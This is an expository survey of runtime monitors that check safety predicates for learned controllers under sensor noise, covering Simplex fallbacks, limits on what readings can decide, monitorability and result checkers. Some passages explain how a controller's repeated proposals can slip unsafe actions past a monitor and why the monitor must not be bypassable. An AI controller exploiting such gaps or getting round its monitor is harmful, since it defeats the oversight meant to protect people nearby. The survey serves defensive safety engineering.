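# Runtime verification of safety predicates for learned controllers under sensor uncertainty

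## What a runtime monitor does and what it knows

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour while the system runs, rather than proving beforehand that it will always behave well. In cars, aircraft and robots, the runtime monitor can usually also intervene. It evaluates a yes-or-no condition, the safety predicate, before an action goes ahead, and a simpler controller takes over if the condition fails. The idea is decades old, but it has drawn new interest because more machines now run on learned controllers. These are programs, usually neural networks, that learned to choose actions through training rather than from rules written by a programmer.

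A current example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, presented on 10 November 2026 as a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and plain-language instructions and outputs movements (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz, it controlled the hands and arms of a humanoid robot, and the company reported a 96% success rate at picking and packing, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That figure counts finished tasks and does not bound how often an arm moves through a space where a person might be standing, in failed or successful runs.

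### Why checking in advance is often not enough

Testing such a controller for rare and serious failures requires a very long record before the result can be trusted. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, and Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, cite an estimate that an autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it does better. The estimate assumes that nobody dies during the test, since a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have about one chance in twenty of covering that distance without a death. Jackson and colleagues also note that any change to the code invalidates the count. This is a bigger problem in practice, because a developer who retrains a controller every month would never finish the test. Commercial aviation has an even stricter standard of about one catastrophic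 failure in a billion flight hours.

The alternative to runtime monitoring is to prove in advance that the controller is safe, which requires a specification. But developers use machine learning for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian because nobody can write down the required relation between input and output. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that a controller that keeps learning in use cannot be verified in advance, even if it happens to be safe, because its behaviour is not yet known and is often partly random.

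A monitor partly avoids both problems because its correctness does not depend on how the learned controller works. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress that the safety mechanism gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. They also warn against treating the mechanism as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

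### One cycle of a monitored system

A monitored machine repeats the same short loop, often many times a second. The sensors deliver a reading. The learned controller uses it to propose an action, for instance "hold this speed". The monitor evaluates the safety predicate on the reading and the proposed action together. If the predicate holds, the action goes to the motors or brakes unaltered. If it fails, the monitor blocks the action, and the fallback controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified separately, supplies one of its own. In symbols, with *y* for the reading, *u* for the proposed action, *u_b* for the fallback's action and *P* for the predicate:

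action carried out = *u* if *P*(*y*, *u*) is true, and *u_b* otherwise.

Some monitors remove unsafe actions from the learned controller's options before it chooses. Others replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which gives smoother control than an abrupt switch. Some monitors hand control back immediately, some as soon as the predicate holds again, and some only after a further condition is met, such as a human operator's approval.

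Hobbs and colleagues write the mechanism as a function of *x*, the machine's true physical state, such as its actual position and speed. This is the usual starting point in control theory, and it makes the mathematics tractable. A real monitor receives only *y*, the sensor reading, with whatever noise, bias and gaps the sensors add. Most of the difficulties in this subject come from using *y* where the theory uses *x*.

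### Simplex and the recoverable state

The best-known form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which goes back to Danbing Seto and Lui Sha. Sha set out the reasoning in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. A high-performance subsystem, which may contain neural networks, normally runs the machine. A high-assurance subsystem, built from well-understood methods, is the fallback. The Boeing 777, for example, pairs a sophisticated primary flight controller with a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

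The hard part is deciding when to switch away from the learned controller. If the machine has momentum, the monitor has to switch before the controller is about to break a safety rule, because by then it may be too late to prevent the violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the rule "do not touch the wall", but no action available to it will prevent the crash. Much of the older work on runtime enforcement intervenes only when the observed sequence of events would start to violate the specification, which can be good enough for software that handles files or messages.

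So the monitor has to test whether the state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from there. This is a stronger condition than the absence of harm. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on Sha's article, lists three requirements. The system must be able to remove control from the faulty subsystem before the state leaves the permitted limits; the fallback must be able to control the machine after the switch; and the state must then stay within the limits and settle at its target. Sha called the set of states that meet all three conditions the recovery region.

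Engineers find that region in two ways. For machines whose motion is close to linear or piecewise linear, Sha's method fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside the permitted limits. The ellipsoid comes from a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy that the fallback controller steadily reduces. A state inside the ellipsoid stays there while the fallback is in charge, so the monitor can use the ellipsoid's surface as the switching boundary. For more complicated machines, such a function may be too hard to find, so the monitor instead simulates the fallback manoeuvre from the current state and checks that it ends somewhere safe. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter does this by predicting the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5g pull-up, and comparing it with a terrain map. Simulation scales better, but its predictions become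 more sensitive to noise the further ahead they reach.

### The braking example

The discussion from here on uses a single example. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The learned controller proposes to hold that speed. The fallback controller's only action is to brake at 6 m/s².

Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*), here 400/12 = 33.3 m. The car also travels some distance before the brakes take effect. Suppose this delay is 0.5 s, measured from the reading and including the wait for the next reading if the present check passes. At 20 m/s the delay adds 10 m, so the car needs 43.3 m in total.

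Because the check counts the half-second wait, a car that passes one check can still stop safely if it fails the next. Suppose the monitor receives an exact distance twenty times a second, so that the car moves 1 m between readings. At 43.5 m the check passes. At the next reading, 42.5 m, it fails and the fallback takes over. By then 0.45 s of the wait remains, so the car needs 9 + 33.3 = 42.3 m to stop, which is less than the 42.5 m available. The result also depends on speed. With only 20 m of clear road, the same car passes only if it is travelling below about 12.8 m/s.

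Now suppose the distance sensor has an error bound of 2 m, meaning that its estimate differs from the true distance by at most 2 m in either direction. If the reading is 45.3 m or more, the true distance is at least 43.3 m, and the monitor can return "safe". If the reading is below 41.3 m, the true distance is below 43.3 m, which is too short, and the monitor returns "unsafe". A reading between 41.3 and 45.3 m fits both a car that can stop and a car that cannot, so the only correct answer is "unknown". The theory of observation addresses whether better processing of the same readings could shrink this range.

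The machine still has to act when the answer is "unknown", and either continuing or braking can be wrong. For example, the sensor may read 44 m when the true distance is 42 m. If the monitor lets the car continue, it admits an unsafe action, which is called a missed violation. Only 32 m remain when the brakes take effect, and the car reaches the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the true distance is instead 45.5 m and the monitor brakes, it refuses a safe action, which is called a false alarm.

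A monitor is sound if it misses no violations as long as its stated assumptions hold. In the example, a simple sound rule is to let the car continue only at readings of 45.3 m or more and to treat "unknown" as a refusal. With this rule, the car may brake at any true distance up to 47.3 m, which is up to 4 m sooner than it must. At 20 m/s that is a fifth of a second, which hardly anyone would notice in a car approaching a wall. But a machine that usually operates near the edge of its safe region could stop constantly under the same rule.

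Soundness alone is therefore easy to achieve. A monitor that never lets the car move is sound but useless, as Jackson and colleagues observe in slightly different terms. False alarms can also reduce safety indirectly by leading people to turn the monitor off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot told researchers during the development of the F-16 system that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. False alarms matter far less for lift doors, where an unnecessary refusal to close delays people by a few seconds or makes them take the stairs, so designers can accept many of them to avoid closing the doors on someone.

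### What has to work for the claim to hold

The trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to be true. For the braking car, it contains the distance sensor with its 2 m bound, the speed measurement, the few lines of code that compare the reading with 45.3, the switch, the fallback controller and the brakes. The learned controller is not in the trusted base, because the car still stops in time whatever command it outputs. This holds only if the learned controller cannot bypass the switch to reach the brakes or access the monitor's memory, so the safety argument must also cover this isolation.

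How much engineers must verify before use is partly a design choice. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance and relies on runtime checks instead. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which the monitor keeps the most recent fallback trajectory it has checked and reverts to it. In such designs, safety depends less on the fallback and more on the code that checks its trajectories and the motion model that code uses.

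Even with every line of code correct, three different things can make a passed check worthless.

The sensor may be off by more than its bound. The speed may also be wrong, though the example has so far treated it as exact. If the car is actually travelling at 21 m/s, it needs 47.3 m to stop, and the extra 3.9 m is nearly twice the allowance for the distance sensor.

A program can misinterpret sensor data even when every measurement is correct. A laser scanner returns thousands of points, and a program has to decide which belong to an obstacle. If it picks out a bridge 60 m away and discards the reflections from a dark car at 40 m, the reported distance to the obstacle is 20 m too long, and no error bound on the laser covers that mistake.

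The model of how the machine moves may also be wrong. A deceleration of 6 m/s² is plausible on a dry road, but on ice the car might manage only 2 m/s² and need 110 m to stop. A monitor that judges the car safe at 46 m will then let it crash, even with no error of measurement or interpretation. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. The usual remedy is a model that allows for a range of behaviour, for example any deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s². The check must then assume the worst value, which here raises the required distance to 60 m and causes many more false alarms.

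Simplex does not address uncertainty about how to interpret sensor data. It pairs the controller with a simple, verified one, but both depend on the same upstream step that turns raw sensor data into "obstacle at 44 m", so perception stays in the trusted base. This was reasonable in the aircraft where engineers first used such designs, because the controller was the complicated part and the instruments measured airspeed or altitude fairly directly. In a self-driving car, perception is more complex and more error-prone than control, and it typically runs on large neural networks of the kind the architecture was supposed to keep out of the trusted base.

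Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor a small perception system of its own but rejected the idea. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when it must, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions, and they argue that a conventional design for a car cannot do all three. For example, a monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the laser points show something close will miss a motorcycle that covers fewer, but with a lower threshold, snowflakes will trigger the brakes. A filter that tells snow from motorcycles would reduce both errors, but it is complex software that would also need to be verified. This argument is informal and depends on a judgement about how simple a good filter can be. Jackson and colleagues propose instead that the main controller supply selected sensor readings as evidence, in a package called a certificate,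 which the monitor only has to check.

The evidence on how far monitors can cope with these doubts starts with mathematical results about what can be inferred from sensor readings and what a program can check on a single run. It then moves to formal proofs for particular designs, statistical guarantees, controlled experiments, and records from systems in service, where the assumptions themselves can be tested.

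## Theory of observation: what no monitor can decide from its sensors

Better processing of the same readings cannot always turn an "unknown" into an answer. In the braking example, a reading of 43.5 m may come from an obstacle 42 m away, where holding speed is unsafe, or 45 m away, where it is safe. The monitor receives the same number in both cases, so it gives the same answer, and an answer of "safe" or "unsafe" is wrong in one of them. A faster computer or a larger neural network would not help, because the reading does not contain the information that separates the cases.

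Randomizing the decision does not help either, because the rates of missed violations and false refusals at this reading add up to 100% whatever probability the designer picks. For example, a monitor that admits the action with probability 0.3 misses the violation 30% of the time if the obstacle is at 42 m, and refuses a safe action 70% of the time if the obstacle is at 45 m.

### The observation inequality

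Usually two states do not look exactly alike to a sensor. Noise makes their readings overlap, so that a reading of 46 m can occur at both distances but is more likely at 45 m. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved an inequality for this general case. It concerns an action *u* that is safe in state *x* and unsafe in state *x′*, and it relates three quantities:

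- α, the probability that the monitor admits *u* when the state is *x′* (a missed violation);
- β, the probability that the monitor refuses *u* when the state is *x* (a false alarm);
- δ, the total variation distance between the readings in the two states. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that *x* and *x′* give to any one event in the readings. It is 0 if the readings follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

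The inequality is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof compares the probability that the monitor admits *u* in each state, which is 1 − β in *x* and α in *x′*. Because the monitor's decision depends only on the readings and its own random choices, these two probabilities differ by at most δ, by the definition of δ. Therefore (1 − β) − α ≤ δ, which rearranges to α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the noise or the monitor's internal design. It also covers a monitor that probes, for instance by turning a sensor or tapping the brakes, as long as δ describes the readings the probing produces.

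For the braking car, suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 m, and compare true distances of 42 m and 45 m. The two bell curves are 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives δ ≈ 0.55. If the designer tolerates a 1% risk of missing a violation at 42 m, the monitor must prevent the car from continuing at 45 m at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.55 = 44% of the time.

The actual false-alarm rate is higher than the minimum the inequality gives. The best test on a single reading admits the action only when the reading is above a threshold, and a 1% miss risk puts that threshold at 46.7 m. A car at 45 m produces a lower reading, and so a false alarm, about 80% of the time. The inequality is exact only for a threshold halfway between the two distances, at 43.5 m, where both error rates are about 23%. No monitor can beat this bound, and one designed to miss very few violations will usually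 have a false-alarm rate well above it.

### More readings and shared biases

If the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings increases the separation from 1.5 to 1.5√*n* standard deviations. A companion paper, *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact condition for achieving error rates α and β under Gaussian noise: the separation must be at least *z*(1−α) + *z*(1−β), where *z*(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. Error rates of 5% each require a separation of 3.29, which takes five readings here. Error rates of 1% each take ten.

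| Independent readings | δ | Lowest refusal rate the inequality allows | Refusal rate of the best test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 44% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 28% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.87 | 12% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

*Refusals at 45 m when the risk of a missed violation at 42 m is 1%.*

A second sensor with equal but independent noise has the same effect as a second reading. Ten readings from one sensor at twenty a second span 0.45 s, during which the car covers 9 m. The monitor would have to use readings from the approach and correct each one for the distance driven since, so the result would also depend on the speed measurement.

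None of this works against a bias that all the readings share. Suppose the sensor has a fixed, unknown bias of up to ±1.5 m. At 42 m with a bias of +1.5 m, the readings scatter around 43.5 m, just as they do at 45 m with a bias of −1.5 m. The two distributions are identical, so δ is 0 however many readings there are. Driving closer does not separate the cases, because both sets of readings shrink by the same amount. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove the general version for linear sensors with Gaussian noise. Their upper bound on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings, but δ stays at zero if no available measurement depends on the difference between the two states.

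Adding a second sensor may not solve this problem. If it can also be off by 1.5 m, both sensors may be off in the same direction, and the monitor still can't distinguish the two states. A second sensor helps if its bias has a tighter bound, or if the designer can justify treating a joint error as very unlikely. That is hard to justify for two units of the same model calibrated by the same procedure.

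This inequality, like any theorem of its kind, starts from two given states and cannot establish how often a machine is near them. The single-reading test that refuses 80% of the time at 45 m refuses about 5% of the time at 50 m and almost never at 55 m. At 20 m/s the car passes from 50 m to 43.3 m in a third of a second, so the ambiguity affects it very little. A robot that works all day within a few metres of its stopping distance would face the ambiguity constantly. Determining which of these situations is typical requires records of use.

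### Why telling two states apart is not enough

A sensor can perfectly distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one and still provide too little information to justify an action. Suppose the car measures distance but not speed. Its sensor easily distinguishes a car at 42 m doing 21 m/s, which cannot stop in time, from a car at 50 m doing 18 m/s, which can. But to admit "hold speed" at 50 m, the monitor must rule out every unsafe state that fits the readings. One such state is a car at 50 m doing 22 m/s, which needs 51.3 m to stop, and more distance readings will never exclude it.

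The companion paper proves this for conditions that depend linearly on the state. Repeated measurement can tell two states apart if the sensors pick up any part of the difference between them, but certifying an action requires the sensors to pick up everything the safety condition depends on, unless some other argument limits the part they miss. In a constructed model of a rotating machine, the sensor plan that was best at detecting violations needed about 8 measurements to test the condition for a hot restart, yet no number of measurements could certify the restart. Moving 0.23% of the measuring effort to a different kind of scan made certification possible with 127 measurements. The numbers are illustrative, but the failure would be easy to overlook in a real design, because a developer who tests a monitor on labelled safe and unsafe cases is measuring how well it tells them apart, which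 is easier than certifying an action.

### Acting without resolving the ambiguity

The case δ = 0 has a long history in control theory. *On observability of discrete-event systems* (Lin and Wonham, 1988) studies machines whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events, some of which the controller cannot see and some of which it cannot prevent. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) summarises the result. A specification is observable if it permits the same next events after any two histories that look the same to the controller. A controller that enforces exactly the specified behaviour exists if and only if the specification is observable and no unpreventable event can break it. Wan, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this work and do not claim the qualitative idea as their own, but they add error rates and a measure of partial overlap.

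Ramadge and Wonham give an example of a controller that ensures safety with incomplete observations. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never occupy the same section. The detectors do not register when a vehicle moves from section 1 to section 2. The controller therefore holds the later vehicle at the station until the earlier one enters section 4. This rule is safe whether the earlier vehicle is in section 1 or section 2, so the controller does not need to distinguish between them, but the later vehicle has to wait longer.

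Wan, Xie and colleagues list three ways to stay safe when sensor readings cannot show whether a state is safe. One is to design the system so that the ambiguous unsafe state never occurs. If the barrier is fixed, for example, a trackside switch 44 m before it could cut the car's drive, so that no car is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 42 m from the barrier. The switch then becomes part of the trusted base.

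The monitor can also allow only actions that are safe in every state it cannot rule out. At 19.5 m/s the car needs 41.4 m to stop, so holding that speed is safe whether the true distance is 42 m or 45 m, and the monitor does not have to determine which.

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang et al., 2027) gives a neater example. A robot must pass through a wall that has one door at heights 0 to 1 and another at heights 2 to 3. A beacon reports the robot's height once, with a fixed bias of either +1 or −1. A report of 1.5 means the true height is 0.5 or 2.5, and both are inside a door. After any other report, the robot stores the number, adds its own movements to it, and steers until the total is between 1 and 2. It can then pass through the wall without determining its true height. This depends on knowing that the bias is exactly +1 or −1.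 If the bias could be anything between those values, a report of 1.5 could also mean a true height of 1.5, where the robot would hit the wall.

If no proposed action is safe in all the remaining states, the fallback controller has to take over. This works only if the fallback is safe in all of them, and it may not be if the monitor waits for certainty before calling it. At a true distance of 42 m, the braking car is already 0.3 m too close to stop in time and would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s. The guarantee that Wan, Xie and colleagues prove therefore covers the fallback only if the monitor made no earlier error.

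A designer may instead accept a limited risk. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, consider dangers that no sensor shows, such as a child about to step out from behind a bus. They choose actions that keep the probability of staying safe for a whole episode, given what is visible, above a set level. That probability is hard to estimate from recorded driving because a human driver may have slowed down for something the data omit, in which case the recorded instances of driving on are the safer ones. Their method corrects for this bias, but it assumes that the hidden factor depends only on the current visible state. A child who stands behind the same bus for several seconds would violate that assumption unless the visible state reflects the child's presence.

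### When the controller can try again

The calculations so far involve one proposed action, but many learned controllers generate several candidates, and some planners submit another proposal after a refusal. A guarantee that holds for each proposal separately can then fail.

Wan, Xie and colleagues describe a monitor that wrongly admits any given unsafe action with probability 5%. Suppose a controller submits candidate actions one at a time and carries out the first that the monitor admits. If every candidate is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that an unsafe action gets through within *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. This holds even if the controller is not designed to defeat the monitor and has no information about it.

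A 5% error rate per proposal gives no usable bound on the risk of repeated attempts until the designer also knows how the errors are related. If the monitor compares every candidate with the same distance reading, a reading that is too high affects all the tests at once, and retrying may add little or no risk. If it runs a fresh random simulation for each candidate, the errors are much closer to independent. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the risks add up, reaching 50% after 10 attempts.

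The remedy is to certify all the admitted actions together. Before the controller chooses, the monitor determines the set of actions it would admit. The set is sound if it contains no unsafe action, and the relevant error rate is the probability that the set is unsound. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that this probability equals the highest risk that any controller can create in one step. The risk cannot exceed this probability, because the machine carries out only proposals from the set. To show that the risk can reach it, they imagine a controller that knows the true state and picks an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. No real controller knows that much, but a guarantee that holds for this one also holds if the real controller is retrained, replaced or deliberately attacked.

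Over a whole run, the probability of a safety violation is at most the sum of these risks over all the checks, plus the probability that the design-time proof for the fallback fails. A monitor that checks twenty times a second makes 72,000 checks in an hour, so keeping this sum below 1% for the hour requires a risk of at most about one in seven million per check. Wan, Xie and colleagues instead recommend using an estimator that supplies the set of states consistent with the readings, with a single stated probability that the true state ever leaves that set during the run. The monitor then uses a deterministic calculation to admit only actions that are safe in every state of the set. The checks add no risk of their own, so the safety guarantee depends on the estimator. The estimator's guarantee must hold for all the measured quantities jointly, because thirteen independent intervals that are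 each correct 95% of the time are all correct only 51% of the time.

All this depends on what the paper calls the no-bypass assumption. The controller must have no way around the monitor, as in any design that leaves the controller out of the trusted base. The certified set also must not depend on information from the controller that isn't already in the monitor's record. A rule that relaxes the check when the controller reports high confidence would break the assumption, since a faulty controller could always report high confidence.

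The last condition seems to rule out the proposal of Jackson and colleagues, in which the controller selects the sensor readings that the monitor examines. However, Wan, Xie and colleagues allow an exception that may cover it, for controller input that cannot make the set unsound. A certificate is therefore acceptable only if no selection of genuine readings, however misleading, can make the monitor pass an unsafe action.

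### What a finite run can settle

Even with perfect sensors, a monitor can observe only the part of a run that has already happened. Computer scientists describe a requirement on a system as a set of permitted infinite runs, called a property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions the field still uses for two basic kinds of property, safety and liveness.

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. "The car never touches the obstacle" is a safety property because nothing the car does after touching the obstacle can undo the violation. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property because a car that has not yet arrived may still do so. Alpern and Schneider proved that every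 property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement to reach the destination without a collision combines the safety property of never colliding with the liveness property of eventually arriving.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, turned this into a rule for monitors. After each step, the monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. As *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out, a monitor normally cannot return "true" for a safety property. It can report a violation or return "inconclusive", but it cannot confirm that the rest of the run will be safe. An hour without an alarm means that no violation has occurred in that hour. In the destination example, by contrast, arrival confirms the property, but no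 finite delay can refute it.

For some properties, a monitor can never reach a verdict. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives the example that every request will eventually be answered. The monitor can never return "false", because an open request may still be answered later, and it can never return "true", because even if all requests so far have been answered, a new one may arrive and go unanswered. Under the usual definition, due to Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, a property is monitorable if every finite record has some continuation that would produce a verdict. The request property is not monitorable, because no finite record, even the empty one, has such a continuation.

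The boundary between monitorable and non-monitorable properties differs from the one between safety and liveness. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, lists a monitorable property that is neither a safety property nor one that a finite run always confirms when it holds. An everyday version might be "either the car eventually reaches the depot, or its warning light stays on for ever". This is monitorable because, from any point, reaching the depot would confirm it. Definitions of monitorability also differ between authors, so *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) treats it as a spectrum.

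A non-monitorable property may still allow a partial check. *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* (Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando, 2022) analyses monitors for such properties. These monitors may return a verdict on some runs and on others reach a point after which no verdict is possible. Engineers can often take the simpler option of adding a deadline. "Every request receives an answer within two seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor with a clock can detect each violation. However, the deadline changes the requirement, and someone has to justify the choice of two seconds.

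These results assume that the monitor has no model of the system, so any continuation is possible. A model rules out some continuations and can allow an earlier verdict. For example, the check for a recoverable state supports a claim about the future from one reading because a model of the brakes rules out the continuations in which the car cannot stop.

When events are hidden, both time and sensing limit what a monitor can detect. Bollig describes a system in which runs with and without a fault produce the same observations forever, so no monitor can detect the fault. In another of his examples, the fault always becomes detectable eventually, but there is no limit on how long that takes. This fault is formally diagnosable, but for a brake failure that would be of little use, because the car needs the diagnosis while it can still stop by other means. The relevant, stricter requirement is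 that the monitor can identify the fault within a fixed number of steps.

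## Theory of checking: which answers can be verified on a single run

A program that interprets sensor readings may return a wrong answer even when the readings contain everything the decision requires. A monitor only has to establish whether the program's answer on one run is right, not prove the program correct for every input. For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it.

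### Finding and checking

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the standard example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group, and even among 1,000 people there are more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a short program can look up all 44,850 pairs and confirm the answer almost at once. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in December 2026.

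The list of names can only verify a "yes" answer. If a search program reports that no such group exists, there is no list to check, and nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would rule out every group. This matters for perception, where the most dangerous mistake is usually to report that nothing is there when something is.

Some answers are easy to check without any extra evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a test, published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, for whether a matrix *C* is the product of two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B*. The test draws a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is right, the two always agree. If *C* is wrong, *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in some column. For any choice of the other entries of *r*, at most one of the two possible values at the position matching that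 column makes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* agree, so the test misses the error at most half the time. Twenty independent draws reduce the risk to at most about one in a million.

Each draw takes about *n*² steps. The fastest known way to compute the product takes about *n*^2.25 steps, according to Fortnow (2026). *Open No More* attributes this result to a large set of AI-generated proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. For *n* = 10,000, a draw takes about a tenth as many steps as computing the product, ignoring constants.

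### Witnesses

For most problems, the checker needs extra output from the program. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and returns an answer *y* and a witness *w* that makes *y* easy to confirm. The checker is a simple program that reads all three and accepts only if *w* proves that *y* is right for *x*. Mehlhorn's slides, also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, set three conditions: a valid witness must exist exactly when the answer is right, the proof that a valid witness implies a right answer must be elementary, and testing whether a witness is valid must be trivial.

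Suppose five warehouse robots share two radio channels, and robots that work close together need different ones. A graph can show each robot as a point, with a line joining each pair that would interfere. If colours stand for channels, two channels are enough when the points can be coloured with two colours so that joined points always differ. A graph that allows this is called bipartite.

If the lines are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, the answer is "yes", and the witness is a colouring with A, C and E red and B and D green. The checker confirms that each of the four lines has one red and one green end. With an extra line from E to A, the answer becomes "no", and the witness is the closed loop A–B–C–D–E–A. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible because it has five lines, an odd number. The checker confirms that the lines exist, form a loop and are odd in number, without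 trying any of the 32 possible colourings.

The usual algorithm colours one point red, its neighbours green, their neighbours red, and so on. To produce these witnesses, it only has to record which neighbour each point got its colour from. If a line joins two points of the same colour, the algorithm traces both back to the start. The two paths are either both even or both odd in length, so once any shared stretch is removed, they form an odd loop with the line.

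The user can trust an accepted answer without knowing that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd cycle. If that theorem were false, the algorithm would sometimes have no witness and the checker would reject a correct answer, but the checker would still never accept a wrong one. For a monitor, this would mean false alarms but no missed violations.

Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after finding a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. Version 2.0 included a test of whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines, and the test wrongly rejected some graphs that can. They corrected the test and made it certifying, although the certifying version was at first much slower on large graphs.

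A checker can have bugs too. Guo, Mukhopadhyay and Cukic (2004), in *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?*, applied formal methods to several LEDA checkers and found a logical error in a checker for maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network. Engineers therefore have to verify the checker as part of the trusted base, which is usually much easier than verifying the algorithm.

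Many witnesses also prove an answer only if the input meets some condition. McConnell and colleagues give the example of binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list. To prove that a number is absent, the algorithm returns two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. If the list is 2, 5, 11, 7, 13, which is not sorted, a search for 7 returns the neighbours 5 and 11. The checker confirms that 7 lies between them, but the answer "absent" is wrong because 7 is in the list. Checking that the list is sorted would require reading all of it, which binary search is meant to avoid.

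The braking monitor's comparison with 45.3 m likewise depends on the sensor's 2 m error bound, which the reading alone cannot confirm.

### An answer with no known witness

Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. That renumbering is a witness for the answer "isomorphic". The answer "not isomorphic" means that every possible renumbering fails, and for 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. A simple difference, such as an unequal number of lines, sometimes proves that two graphs are not isomorphic, but nobody knows a type of short witness that works for every non-isomorphic pair.

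Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of checkers that need no witness and instead run the program again on other inputs. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, explain their checker for this problem. Suppose a program has answered that graphs *G*₁ and *G*₂ are not isomorphic. One round of the check has four steps:

1. The checker tosses a coin, which the program cannot see, to choose *G*₁ or *G*₂.
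2. It renumbers the points of the chosen graph at random, which gives a shuffled graph *H*.
3. It runs the program on *G*₁ and *H*, and then on *G*₂ and *H*.
4. It passes the round only if the program answers "isomorphic" for the graph chosen by the coin and "not isomorphic" for the other.

If the two graphs differ, *H* matches only one of them, and a correct program passes every round. If the original answer was wrong, *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the same graph with different numbering. Randomly renumbering either one then gives the same distribution, so *H* contains no information about the coin, and no program can be expected to match the coin more than half the time. Each round uses a new coin, so a wrong answer survives 20 rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

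This is the case δ = 0 again, but here the ambiguity limits the untrusted program instead of the monitor.

The one-in-a-million figure is a probability over the checker's coin tosses, so it holds for every pair of graphs and every program, including one written to deceive the checker. The reliability of an error rate measured on test data, by contrast, depends on how closely later inputs resemble that data.

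More rounds reduce the risk quickly. Suppose a monitor needs such an answer at each of its 72,000 checks in an hour, and the program is wrong every time. The probability of accepting at least one wrong answer during that hour is about 7% with 20 rounds per check and below 1% with 23.

If the program instead answers "isomorphic", the checker uses the program to build the renumbering. It marks one point in each graph and runs the program on the marked graphs. If the answer is "not isomorphic", it tries a different point in the second graph. The checker fixes the points one at a time until it either has a complete renumbering, which it can test directly, or finds that the program's answers contradict each other.

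A pass does not show that the program is right about other graphs. The checker can also reject a right answer if the program has faults elsewhere. For example, a program that is right about *G*₁ and *G*₂ but wrong about *G*₁ and *H* fails the round. Arora and Barak's definition of a checker allows such false alarms.

### Whether perception allows such a check

The Blum-Kannan checker must be able to rerun the program on fresh inputs whose correct answers are known. The answers are known because the checker constructs *H* itself from a graph it selects.

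Suppose a neural network reports that a camera image contains no pedestrian. The checker can rerun the network, but if one run takes 20 ms, the 40 runs needed for 20 rounds take 0.8 s, during which the braking car travels 16 m. Parallel hardware would shorten the delay, but most networks return the same output for the same image, so the checker needs new images.

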